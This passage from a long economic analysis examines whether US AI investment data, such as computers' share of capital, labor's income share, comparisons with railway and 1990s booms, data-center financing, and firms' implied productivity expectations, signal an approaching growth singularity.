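Prices explain much of that loss. The value of private assets rose by 28% between 2020 and 2022, largely because the cost of replacing houses and other buildings rose sharply. Equipment's share of the total fell from 14.3% to 13.0% over the same period. A fall in construction costs would likewise raise information capital's share, even if no servers were added.

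Data-center buildings count as structures, not as information capital. Reclassifying them would change little, because a year of construction, even at October's annual rate of $105 billion, is about 0.1% of private assets.

### From spending to the capital stock

Computers made up around 7% of private fixed investment in mid-2026 but probably less than 1% of private capital. The gap follows from how quickly they lose value. If a stock K grows at a steady rate g and loses a fraction δ to depreciation each year, investment I has to cover both:

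I = δK + gK, so K = I ÷ (δ + g)

Here g is real growth. In 2024, private investment was $5.2 trillion and the stock of private assets was $70.3 trillion, so δ + g was about 7%. Intellectual property wears out faster. Poleg finds that it makes up 40.5% of new business investment but only 15.1% of the stock, so its δ + g must be about 2.7 times the average for business assets.

Computers are a more extreme case. Nordhaus's 0.5% share for 2012 corresponds to a stock of about $183 billion, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts that year's investment at $104 billion. Investment was therefore about 57% of the stock, or between 51% and 63% given the rounding in his figure. Spending had barely grown for years, so nearly all of that 57% was depreciation. This rate is close to what the shortest lifespans claimed for AI chips imply, since writing off each purchase evenly over three years gives about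 50%.

At that rate, investment of $406 billion a year supports a stock of about $710 billion, or 1% of the $73.4 trillion of private assets at the end of 2025. If AI servers keep their value better and companies write them off over five years, the stock would be $1.2 trillion, or 1.7%.

The next table shows computers' share for each year. It uses the 57% rate and assumes other private capital grows by 4.4% a year, as private assets did in 2025. Spending is $406 billion in 2026 in both cases.

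| End of year | Spending stays at $406 billion | Spending grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 2030 | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 2035 | 0.6% | 5.4% |

If the boom levels off, computers' share stops rising within about two years and then slips as other assets grow. If growth continues, the share would be only 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, but the difference should be visible because the share would still be rising. Computers would be worth about $690 billion if the boom levels off and $1 trillion if growth continues.

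Nordhaus's simulation involves much higher levels. To see what reaching them would require, suppose computers settled at a constant share of total investment.

| Computers' share of private capital | Share of investment needed if computers' δ + g is 57% | Share needed if it is 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 4% |
| 5% | 29% | 20% |
| 10% | 47% | 34% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% |
| 80% | 97% | 95% |

The last row is stricter than necessary, because the 80% in Nordhaus's simulation is a share of income, and short-lived assets earn more income per dollar. For every asset to return 5% after depreciation, a dollar of computers must earn 62 cents a year, while a dollar of other assets, which lose 5% of their value a year, must earn only 10 cents. If computers earned 80% of all income, and workers and the owners of other assets split the rest equally, computers would be about 56% of the capital stock.

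Computers could not reach even 56% of private capital at ordinary growth rates. If spending on computers grew by 30% a year and GDP by 5%, that spending would equal GDP by about 2047, and computers would still be only around 40% of private capital. Either GDP growth would have to accelerate first, or companies would have to let their other buildings and machines decay. Including software doesn't remove the problem. FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* implies software investment of around $755 billion in 2025, about half the value of the entire software stock, so software loses value nearly as fast as computers do.

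The share for computers would therefore come near Nordhaus's level only after growth had accelerated, too late to serve as a warning. A rise from 1% to 5% would be more informative, because it would take nearly a decade of 30% growth and few ordinary booms last that long.

### Labor's share of income

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income (GDP measured by adding up incomes) in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times (2026). If this continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

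The other 50.4% includes profit, but also taxes on production, rent, depreciation and the income of self-employed people, much of which pays for their labor. Nordhaus's doubts about housing apply here too. Higher rents raise both landlords' income and the rent that the accounts assume homeowners pay themselves, and neither increase comes from machines replacing workers.

The timing also points to other causes. If capital's share kept rising at the pace Nordhaus found after 2000, nearly half a point a year, it was already more than 5 points above its 2010 level when ChatGPT appeared. The tracker's "strong" rating could therefore have arisen without any AI spending. At that pace, the share would rise from 50.4% to 80% by about 2090, close to Nordhaus's estimate of 2100 despite the different definition of income.

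AI's direct effect on labor's share is probably small so far. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of the rental value of AI computing rose by about 0.6% of GDP between 2023 and 2025. If the entire increase had gone to owners at workers' expense, labor's share would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The actual effect should be smaller because some of the rent pays for electricity and staff. This calculation excludes wages that AI may have held down elsewhere, which would be the more important effect if a singularity were approaching.

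Chip profits may matter about as much. Epoch AI's estimate of the missing growth in GDP implies that Nvidia's US operating profit rose by about 0.3% of GDP over a year. Since total income rises along with profit, that would reduce labor's share by about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly a third of a typical year's decline since 2000. AI could therefore account for a large part of the latest decline without having replaced any workers. Such supplier profits are also typical of an ordinary boom.

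Depreciation also slightly raises the share of gross income that doesn't go to workers. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), a response to an essay predicting that labor's share will fall to zero, lists the depreciation rate among the issues that such arguments conflate. Gross income includes the money that companies set aside to replace old machines, so a shift toward short-lived servers raises the non-labor share even if owners are no better off. If computers are written off over three to five years, annual depreciation on them is only about $50 billion higher in 2026 than in 2023. That is less than 0.2% of GDP, but it would grow quickly if the boom continued.

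A fall in labor's share would be more informative in industries that buy AI than in those that sell it. Even in the industries that buy it, economists would have to add back the rent paid for cloud AI, because the accounts treat that rent as an ordinary expense, as Bontadini and colleagues note.

### Who earns the money when someone buys electronics

Two of the tracker's neutral ratings come from a measure called the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the portion of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital across the product's whole supply chain.

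Suppose a company sells a device for $100. It pays its workers $30, earns $20 on its own capital and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker pays $10 in wages, earns $30 on its factory and buys $10 of metal from a mine, whose workers and owners each receive $5. Capital receives $20 of the $50 in value that the device maker adds, or 40%. Along the whole supply chain, capital receives $20 + $30 + $5, or 55% of the price.

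For each industry, the calculation is

supply-chain capital share = own capital income per dollar of sales + the sum, over all suppliers, of (purchases per dollar of sales × that supplier's capital share)

At 100%, machines would make machines with no paid labor at any stage, which the lab calls a full self-replication loop. Below 100%, a shortage of workers limits how fast the machines can multiply. If markets are competitive and the share stays constant, doubling all the capital in the chain with the same number of workers multiplies output by 2 to the power of the share. Output rises by 46% if the share is 55%, and by 87% if it is 90%. It doubles only at 100%, where each new round of machines adds as much as the last and a lack of workers no longer slows growth.

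Electronics is an especially useful industry to watch because it produces the computers that would have to reproduce themselves. The lab finds that the industry's supply-chain capital share is flat or slightly falling. Companies have been ordering far more computers, but there is no sign that making them takes less labor per dollar. This is consistent with an ordinary boom, whereas the feedback loop behind a singularity requires the capital share to rise.

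The highest capital share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak earlier in the century. This indicator is less informative because an industry that mostly owns buildings or oil wells can have a high capital share without being able to produce more of either by itself.

The flat reading for electronics could hide a change in how companies make AI chips, because the category covers far more than AI servers, including phones and medical instruments. If the lab's data cover only American suppliers, they also leave out the Asian chip factories, which may need much less labor. *Explosive growth from substitution* identifies labor's share of the AI supply chain as the most uncertain number in judging how close explosive growth is, and finds no serious attempt to measure it.

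A rise in capital's share in electronics wouldn't immediately show a lasting change either. FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products* tracks that share for the US industry, excluding its suppliers. It climbed from 14% in 1987 to 22% in 1997, then fell back to 14% by 1999, even though companies were still buying more computers every year. High chip prices could also temporarily raise capital's share across the supply chain. A lasting change would have to show up in the labor needed to build each machine, from the chip factory to final assembly.

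## Comparison with earlier investment booms

Americans have several times invested an unusually large part of national income in a new technology. They did so with railways, electricity and highways, and again in the 1990s, when capital's share in electronics rose and then fell. Economists compare these booms with the AI build-out by dividing annual investment by GDP.

### The $10.3 trillion projection

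The most widely quoted comparison comes from Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School. He projects that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That would be more than any of the earlier US infrastructure booms he examines.

He starts with the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He assumes that this cost rises by 4% a year and multiplies it by the capacity he expects developers to build.

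EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* describes a scenario in which developers finish 182.8 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later, but never complete a further 226.9 gigawatts. At 2025 costs, the 182.8 gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion. Rising costs and early spending on the later projects presumably account for the rest of the $10.3 trillion.

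Faster economic growth would lower the 3.63% share of GDP only slightly. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, 许's Chinese transcript of an October podcast interview, gives a share of about 3.5% if GDP grows by 5% a year before inflation, and about 3% if AI raises real growth to 4%. The amount of capacity matters more. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft assumed 200 gigawatts and no rise in costs, for a total of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP. His total six months later was a quarter higher.

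Most of the $10.3 trillion is still a forecast. The five largest spenders' capex was a little over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026. The two years together make up less than an eighth of the projected total, even including the firms' spending abroad. To reach $10.3 trillion, companies would have to spend about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, or roughly 4% of GDP.

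Furman writes that the build-out is "set to be among the largest" in peacetime. He puts spending above the old trend at 1.3% of GDP, well below the railways' average. Some readers have treated the forecast as if it had already come true. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Economy*, for example, calls the build-out "already the largest in all of American history."

### Why the rankings change

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for earlier booms also changed between March and September.

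| Boom | Average share of GDP, March draft | Average share of GDP, September version |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Not given | 0.7% |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% (1996–2003) |
| AI (projected, 2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Electrification ranked above telecommunications in March and well below it in September. Railways still ranked first among the historical booms after the revision, but the order of the smaller ones is clearly uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh himself said in the interview that the historical estimates don't all use the same basis.

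Published figures for railway investment differ most when some are averages and others are peaks. According to Ahamed (2026) in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, railway construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. Tunguz, in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, gives a peak of 6%.

Part of the spread may come from different estimates of GDP. Official US figures begin in 1929, so historians have to reconstruct earlier totals from incomplete records. Ahamed's numbers imply a GDP of slightly more than $8 billion. The same $400 million would be 4% of a $10 billion GDP or 6% of a $6.7 billion GDP.

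The choice between peak and average can reverse the ranking. An article from Columbia Business School describes AI investment of 2.8% of GDP as larger than the railway boom "at its peak." That share is above the railways' 2.4% average, but railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years. The newer projection for AI, an average of 3.63%, is also below that level. A comparison of peaks would probably be close to a tie, because AI spending would also have to exceed 4% in some years to average 3.63%.

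Which boom is larger also depends on what each figure includes. The railway figure leaves out locomotives and cars, while the AI figure includes servers, which do a similar job in a data center. Buildings and power infrastructure are about a third of a campus's cost, so without computing equipment the projected build-out would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure. Adding the trains to the railway figure would be better than removing the servers from the AI figure. This would narrow AI's lead, but would eliminate it only if the trains cost more than half as much as the track and stations.

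How the AI boom compares with the technology boom of the 1990s depends on whether economists measure the level of investment or its increase. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) finds that total US investment in information technology reached 5% of GDP by mid-2025, above its peak in 2000. But the part it attributes to AI, which is data centers and factories for chips and electronics, was only about 1% of GDP, half the increase in technology investment during the 1990s.

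*Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026) uses a broader measure that covers all equipment and intellectual property. A chart from the investment company Vanguard instead shows how much each boom's investment rose as a share of GDP from its starting point.

| Measure, as a share of GDP | 1990s boom | AI build-out | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology investment (Aldasoro and colleagues) | Under 5% at its peak | 5% in mid-2025 | AI, slightly |
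| Increase during the boom (Aldasoro and colleagues) | About 2 points | About 1 point by mid-2025 | 1990s |
| All equipment and intellectual property (Li) | 11.5% in 2000 | Slightly less in early 2026 | 1990s, slightly |
| Increase since the start (Vanguard) | 1.2 points, telecoms only | 1.1 points by the fourth year | About equal |
| Annual average (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 1.1%, telecoms only | 3.6%, projected | AI, by far |

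AI investment looks far larger than the 1990s boom only in the projection. The mid-2025 figures now understate AI investment, but Furman's figure for the third quarter of 2026, 1.3% above trend, is still only about two-thirds of the 1990s increase.

### What happened after the railway boom

Governments paid for most of the highways, so railways and telecommunications are closer parallels to a boom led by private companies. The US railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, according to Ahamed. Companies built competing lines along the same routes and long lines through thinly populated states. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

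Jay Cooke, the country's best-known banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began to fund construction with deposits that his bank's customers could withdraw at any time. In September, New York's largest banks stopped lending to him, and his bank closed.

Within two years, railways had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds, and construction of new lines had almost ceased. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reports that more than 100 railways were ruined and that the depression lasted five years. Overbuilding was one cause, and another was the war between France and Prussia, which had already made European investors less willing to buy American bonds.

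Railway construction later recovered, and smaller booms in 1881 and 1893 also ended in busts. Ahamed credits the railways with driving US growth for half a century. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) concludes that both railways and the internet had a limited effect on national productivity at first and a sizeable one later, but it doesn't estimate the size of the later effect.

### What happened after the 1990s

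Aldasoro and colleagues compare six earlier investment booms in four countries. In the year after a boom ended, GDP growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. The slowdown was largest after the US technology boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. They find little evidence that growth was faster over the following five years.

That result is limited evidence about technology because four of the six booms were in oil or mining, and one was in Japanese commercial property. It also uses growth during the boom as the baseline, and the investment itself had raised that growth. Growth before the boom would be a better baseline for judging whether the new capital did any good.

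The 1990s investment boom looks better in the productivity data. Output per hour grew faster on average in 2000–2007 than in the 1990s, even though the boom had collapsed. Average growth then fell by nearly half in 2007–2019. The technology had probably made workers more productive, but the faster growth lasted only a few years. According to an IMF article (2026), official statistics masked the early gains from information technology. If so, the improvement began sooner than these averages suggest, but that would not explain the later slowdown.

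### How a useful technology can lead to overinvestment

Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models a boom that raises productivity and still ends in a bust. In the model, a new technology can raise productivity up to a limit, but only as companies install the equipment that uses it. Nobody knows the limit in advance. Investors learn they have passed it when new equipment adds less output than before.

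Suppose that the technology can raise productivity by 20% and that, once its potential is used up, adding 1% to the capital stock raises output by a third of 1%. Capital and output both start at 100.

| Capital | Output | Extra output per unit of capital added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | |
| 131 | 131 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 137 | 0.3 |

Output rises in step with capital up to 131 (original level = 100), because each new machine also spreads the technology. Beyond that, companies have more capital than they can use profitably, so investment falls. Output stays at least 31% above its original level but no longer grows quickly.

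In Li's model, investment accelerates before the bust if success makes investors optimistic enough. This depends on the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that the limit lies just ahead, given that investors haven't reached it yet. If the hazard rate falls by more than half each time the technology proves twice as powerful, investors should keep building faster. They may then overshoot, even though their decisions were sensible given what they knew. In one version of the model, the boom lasts nine years before they overshoot.

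During the boom, output in the model grows in proportion to capital, as it would if machines could reproduce themselves without workers. An economist who saw only those years could easily mistake a temporary boom for the start of a singularity. In the model, investment and productivity can rise together for years without growth continuing to accelerate. This doesn't establish that AI will follow the same path, because the model assumes that the technology improves productivity by a fixed amount.

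### Who is buying, and what they buy

In the 1990s, nearly all the growth in technology investment came from companies that used the technology. Aldasoro and colleagues find that technology producers are driving the current boom. That makes the AI boom more like the railway boom, when owners also built ahead of demand. A cloud company has to guess what its customers will want, whereas a bank that buys computers for its own staff has some idea how they will be used.

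AI equipment also loses value faster than railway track, which outlasted many of the companies that laid it and which later owners could still use. An AI bust would leave behind useful buildings and power connections, but about two-thirds of a campus's cost is computing equipment, which becomes obsolete within several years. Van Nieuwerburgh's method seems to count each campus's chips only once, so companies would have to spend more than he projects to keep older campuses up to date.

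Servers' short lifetimes could end a glut sooner, though. Li assumes that capital never wears out, so excess equipment stays in his model until the economy needs it. Much of the excess in servers would disappear within a few years, and companies that still had customers would have to start buying again.

AI investment stimulates the US economy less than its share of GDP suggests because much of the spending goes to imports. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that this investment will reach 3.63% of GDP. If imports account for 90% of spending on computing equipment and 10% of spending on construction and power, only about 1.3% of GDP would go to American production. On that basis, the railways gave US producers more business relative to GDP, unless they bought more than two-fifths of their materials and labor abroad.

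### From profits to debt

Railway companies raised more than three-quarters of their construction money by selling bonds, according to Ahamed, so even a temporary fall in revenue could bankrupt them. The large technology companies, by contrast, paid for most of the early AI build-out from profits and turned to borrowing and leases only as their spending grew.

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that about 60% of the $2.9 trillion the build-out may require over 2025–2028 would come from equity, including the companies' own money, and 40% from debt. Debt's overall share is much lower than it was for the railways. But the technology companies put much of their own money into chips, while outside lenders finance more of the buildings and power systems. Debt often covers 70 to 80% of the cost of these, about the same as for the railways.

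Some projects borrow even more. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a data-center project worth about $30 billion, to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, or 90% of the project's value. If that value fell by just over 10%, the owners' stake would be gone and lenders would depend on Meta's guarantee.

Meta will rent the site from 2029 under a series of four-year leases. It can leave when a lease ends, but it must then cover the shortfall if the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. Accounting rules currently keep both the rent for any renewal and this guarantee off Meta's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh also cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of which is off their balance sheets.

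Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on public markets, have become another important source of money. Aldasoro and colleagues put the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion, almost 8% of all their lending. The funds charge AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, while stock investors value the same industry as if its profits will be exceptional. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. A third possibility is that shareholders are paying for a small chance of enormous profits, which lenders would not share.

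Technology companies are still much stronger borrowers than most railways were in 1873. Van Nieuwerburgh also notes that many AI projects match long-term debt with long-term assets, whereas Cooke funded a railway with deposits that people could withdraw at any time. This is less reassuring when the debt is secured on chips, which may lose most of their value before the loan ends.

In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that structures like Hyperion's carry about $1.4 trillion in debt, around half of it held by banks. He doesn't know whether a bust would resemble 2001, when stock prices collapsed but banks held up, or 2008, when losses spread through the banking system. Regulators don't yet collect enough information to tell.

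### A product that does research

Unlike the differences above, AI's possible use in research might keep growth accelerating. A railway can't be used to design better railways, and once a line connects two cities, a second one adds much less. An AI system that improved chips and AI models would make the next round of investment more productive than the last. If it also made discoveries in other industries, the benefits would not depend on selling ever more computing.

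Under Li's model, if AI research raised the technology's maximum effect on productivity by 5% every year, companies in the example above could add about 7.6% to their capital each year without overshooting, and output would grow equally fast. The boom would no longer have to end, but growth would be steady. Growth would accelerate only if research produced larger improvements over time, perhaps 5% in one year, 6% in the next and 7% the year after.

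The 1990s are a reason to doubt that this will happen just because AI helps researchers. Computers also helped engineers design better computers, and scientists in almost every field used them, but investment still collapsed and productivity growth eventually slowed. Computers sped up calculation, but people still had to do the slower work of choosing problems, running experiments and interpreting the results.

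AI might also take over some research work, which earlier computers could not do. This is a good reason not to assume AI will repeat the history of railways or the internet. But research also needs laboratories, clinical trials and new factories, any of which could become the next bottleneck. As the easier discoveries run out, the same amount of improvement may also require more and more research.

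Spending records don't help much in choosing between these views, because companies buy much the same servers for research and for answering customers' questions. Korinek and McKelvey guess the split between the two in their estimates.

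## What the investment implies about the growth that firms expect

Companies know more about their own plans than spending records show, and their spending reflects the growth they expect. A firm that does not expect to sell more computing next year has little reason to double the number of servers it owns. Wachter and Wachter use this logic to estimate how much AI productivity would have to rise to make the capital spending of the five largest spenders worthwhile.

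### From spending to productivity

They split the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector,

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

In this model, AI firms at first only replace worn-out equipment, and then their productivity jumps. Their servers now earn more than they cost, so the firms buy more until another dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its depreciation and the return investors require. They reach that point when capital has grown by the same factor as productivity. The growth of capital therefore measures the size of the jump, provided the required return doesn't change.

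The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and the spending only replaced it, they owned $620 billion of capital. Their capex for 2024–2027, including forecasts, totals $2,452 billion. After a jump by a factor of x, that money has to replace one year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock to x times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

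155 + 620(x − 1) + 3 × 155x = 2,452, so x ≈ 2.7

Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when Wachter and Wachter published the calculation in June 2026. Most of the 2026 portion has now been spent, but the $1,090 billion for 2027 is still a forecast. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Implied jump in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold |
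| Spending in 2027 stays at its 2026 level | 2.4-fold |
| Spending in 2027 falls back to its 2022 level | 1.8-fold |
| Capital loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2-fold |
| Prices are 10% higher than in 2022 | 2.5-fold |
| The required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2-fold |

Wachter and Wachter do not adjust dollar figures for inflation because they expect cumulative inflation of only 8–12%, and the table supports this. They also think the required return has probably risen, which would make the jump larger. Their use of worldwide spending hardly affects the 2.7 either. If the US share of capex was the same before and after 2024, counting only US spending would reduce the old stock and the new spending in the same proportion.

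### From productivity to GDP

The AI sector made up about 3% of the model's economy before the jump. Multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP, which is Wachter and Wachter's "moderate" scenario.

The same figure follows from the increase in the firms' capital alone, which is about $1.05 trillion. To return 15% a year while losing 25% of its value each year, that capital must earn 40% a year, or about $420 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital receives a third of the AI sector's income and workers receive the rest, so the sector's output must rise by three times as much, or $1.26 trillion. That is 5% of the model's $24 trillion economy.

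The one-third capital share is a standard figure for the whole economy, but data centers employ few people. If capital received two-thirds of the sector's income, the same investment would imply only 2.6% more GDP. The data are also worldwide, so if 70 to 75% of the new capital is in the United States, the original 5% becomes a little under 4%. Even 2.6% would be well above Acemoglu's estimate, cited by Wachter and Wachter, of a 0.7% productivity gain over ten years.

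### Assumptions about later booms

Their larger numbers depend on further jumps in productivity, each as big as the first.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The investment data support only the first row. For the other two, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and again in 2030, because 50% is the most uncertain probability. Extra GDP averages about 26% across the three scenarios. It would average 8.5% if the chance were 10% each year.

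The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the others as tail scenarios. Wachter and Wachter give those other scenarios a combined probability of 75%, which is too high for tails. But no spending data support that estimate, so the Windfall Trust is right to put more weight on the moderate case.

The "singularity" scenario is also milder than the name suggests. Extra GDP of 58% over seven years compounds to 6.8% a year, while Nordhaus's threshold is growth above 20%. Most of the gain would come in a burst after 2028, though. (The paper's introduction gives this scenario about 40%, but its abstract and results give 58%.)

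Wachter and Wachter derive their expected long-run growth rate of about 7% a year from the stock market. Thirty-year inflation-protected government bonds yielded 2.7%. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want another 5 percentage points for the risk of owning stocks, for a total return of roughly 8% after inflation. Dividends provide only 1 percentage point of that return, so they must grow by about 7% a year after inflation to provide the rest. For AI productivity to grow that fast on average, it must have about a 4% chance each year of jumping 2.7-fold.

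The 7% estimate is fragile. If investors wanted only 3 extra points for holding stocks, the implied growth would be 5%. The dividend yield also leaves out the money companies return through share buybacks. The 7% applies to the AI sector, so GDP growth approaches it only as that sector comes to dominate the economy. In simulations that start from the moderate scenario, expected extra GDP reaches 30% by 2050, or about 1 percentage point a year after 2030. The middle 80% of simulated paths run from 5% to 58%, and 44% of all paths never have a further jump. In simulations that start from the singularity scenario, the expected figure is 231%, with a range from 58% to 440%.

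The first jump is less certain than the calculation makes it look, because firms may be building for jumps that haven't happened. In the model,

desired capital ∝ productivity × [(1 − p) + p × J^(2/3)]^(3/2)

where p is the chance of a jump in the coming year and J is its size. Wachter and Wachter set p near zero until 2028. They acknowledge that if firms were already anticipating later jumps, the first one would be somewhat smaller. It could be much smaller. Each row below justifies the same 2.7-fold increase in capital.

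| Jump so far | Chance of a jump in the coming year | Size of that jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 0% | |
| 1.9-fold | 50% | 1.9-fold |
| None | 50% | 4.9-fold |
| None | 25% | 10-fold |

In the last row, the firms are making a sensible bet that they will probably lose. Spending alone can't distinguish these cases. National productivity figures show no acceleration during the build-out. This fits the lower rows at least as well as the first, although delays in adopting AI could also explain it.

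### Other reasons to spend

Firms' expectations may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and say that their method measures the jump that managers believe in. They write that if customers do not want the computing, the build-out will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

Firms may also overbuild to keep rivals from winning. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that when the winner of a research race takes the whole market, each company invests as if it might win, and together they invest too much. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps are 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

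These figures don't fully answer the objection, because a company can expect to grow by taking market share from its rivals. Suppose five firms each have a fifth of a market that isn't growing, and each expects to end up with 54% of it. Each would then want 2.7 times as much capital, but at most one could be right. The actual market is growing, with cloud revenue rising by well over 20% a year in 2025. But capital is growing much faster, and a race for market share could explain part of the difference.

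AI companies could also take sales from firms outside the AI industry. Wachter and Wachter hold the rest of the economy's output constant to isolate AI's contribution. Suppose instead that $500 billion of the extra $1.26 trillion in AI output replaces the work of software firms, call centers and publishers. If the displaced workers find equally productive jobs, GDP still rises by the full $1.26 trillion. If they stay idle, it rises by only $760 billion, or about 3%. The AI companies' profits could be the same in both cases, so their willingness to invest is weak evidence of which one they expect.

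The true jump would be larger than the estimate if firms were holding back capacity to keep prices high, as a monopolist does, or if cautious managers were investing too little. Wachter and Wachter also omit xAI, CoreWeave and other builders. They consider their figures conservative compared with some AI executives' public forecasts, but those forecasts are weak support because the executives are raising money for the same build-out.

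### Which companies are optimistic

The San Francisco Fed's May 2026 study measures optimism more directly. It uses transcripts of US public companies' quarterly earnings calls from 2012 to the third quarter of 2025. Public companies account for about 60% of business investment.

In each call, the economists found the sentences that mention AI or related terms, such as "machine learning." The company's score is the number of positive words in those sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the length of the call. A company counts as AI-positive in a quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for the whole period. The share of such companies rose from almost zero in 2016 to nearly 25% in late 2025. The economists then matched the scores with capex and research spending from company accounts.

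In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew about 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at the rest. All the growth in public companies' capex since early 2024 came from the AI-positive group, while capex at other companies fell slightly. The largest 1% of companies supplied 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies added to capex growth in 2025, and 7 of the 8 points they added to research spending. Most of this came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

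Optimism about AI is widespread, but only a few of the optimistic companies are investing much more. This makes sense if the smaller companies rent their computing, and the San Francisco Fed's economists think demand from these companies is one reason the largest ones are building data centers. Because so few companies are investing much more, Wachter and Wachter's inference depends on the judgment of a few management teams that watch one another closely. If demand disappoints, the same few companies will bear most of the cost.

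The study shows that optimism and investment go together, but it can't show that the optimism came first. A chief executive who has just committed $100 billion to data centers has a strong reason to sound optimistic about AI. The score also doesn't measure how much growth a company expects, because "strong demand" counts the same whether the speaker expects a good year or a change as large as the industrial revolution.

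### What confidence in full automation would justify

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE*, reverses the calculation. It starts with assumptions about how much computing is needed to automate work, then calculates the investment that would maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

When Epoch AI launched its *GATE* model in March 2025, it predicted that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal investment for 2025 under GATE's default settings at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a year or two would be worth a huge outlay.

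The five firms in Wachter and Wachter's total spent $381 billion in 2025, about one sixty-sixth of that amount. Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with more cautious assumptions. Assuming that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the initial investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks reduced it to about 15% of world output, still far above the five firms' forecast spending for 2026, which is around 0.7%.

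Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. A simpler explanation is that investors don't share the model's assumptions. With its default settings, GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model also assumes a single planner who counts every benefit to society, whereas a real company counts only its own profits and must consider competitors. Since GATE has no prices or interest rates, economists can't check it against financial markets.

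Despite these flaws, the comparison is useful. AI companies are spending far more than they would if they expected ordinary growth in demand, but far less than they would if they were confident of automating most work within a few years. Their spending is consistent with Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, or with a small chance of something much larger.

### Real interest rates

Interest rates depend on everyone who saves or borrows, so they are a broader measure of expectations than the plans of five companies. The real interest rate is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that it should be high if people expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to kill everyone, and with less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest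 version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth of consumption per person

If impatience is 1%, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so Chow and his coauthors concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly mistaken.

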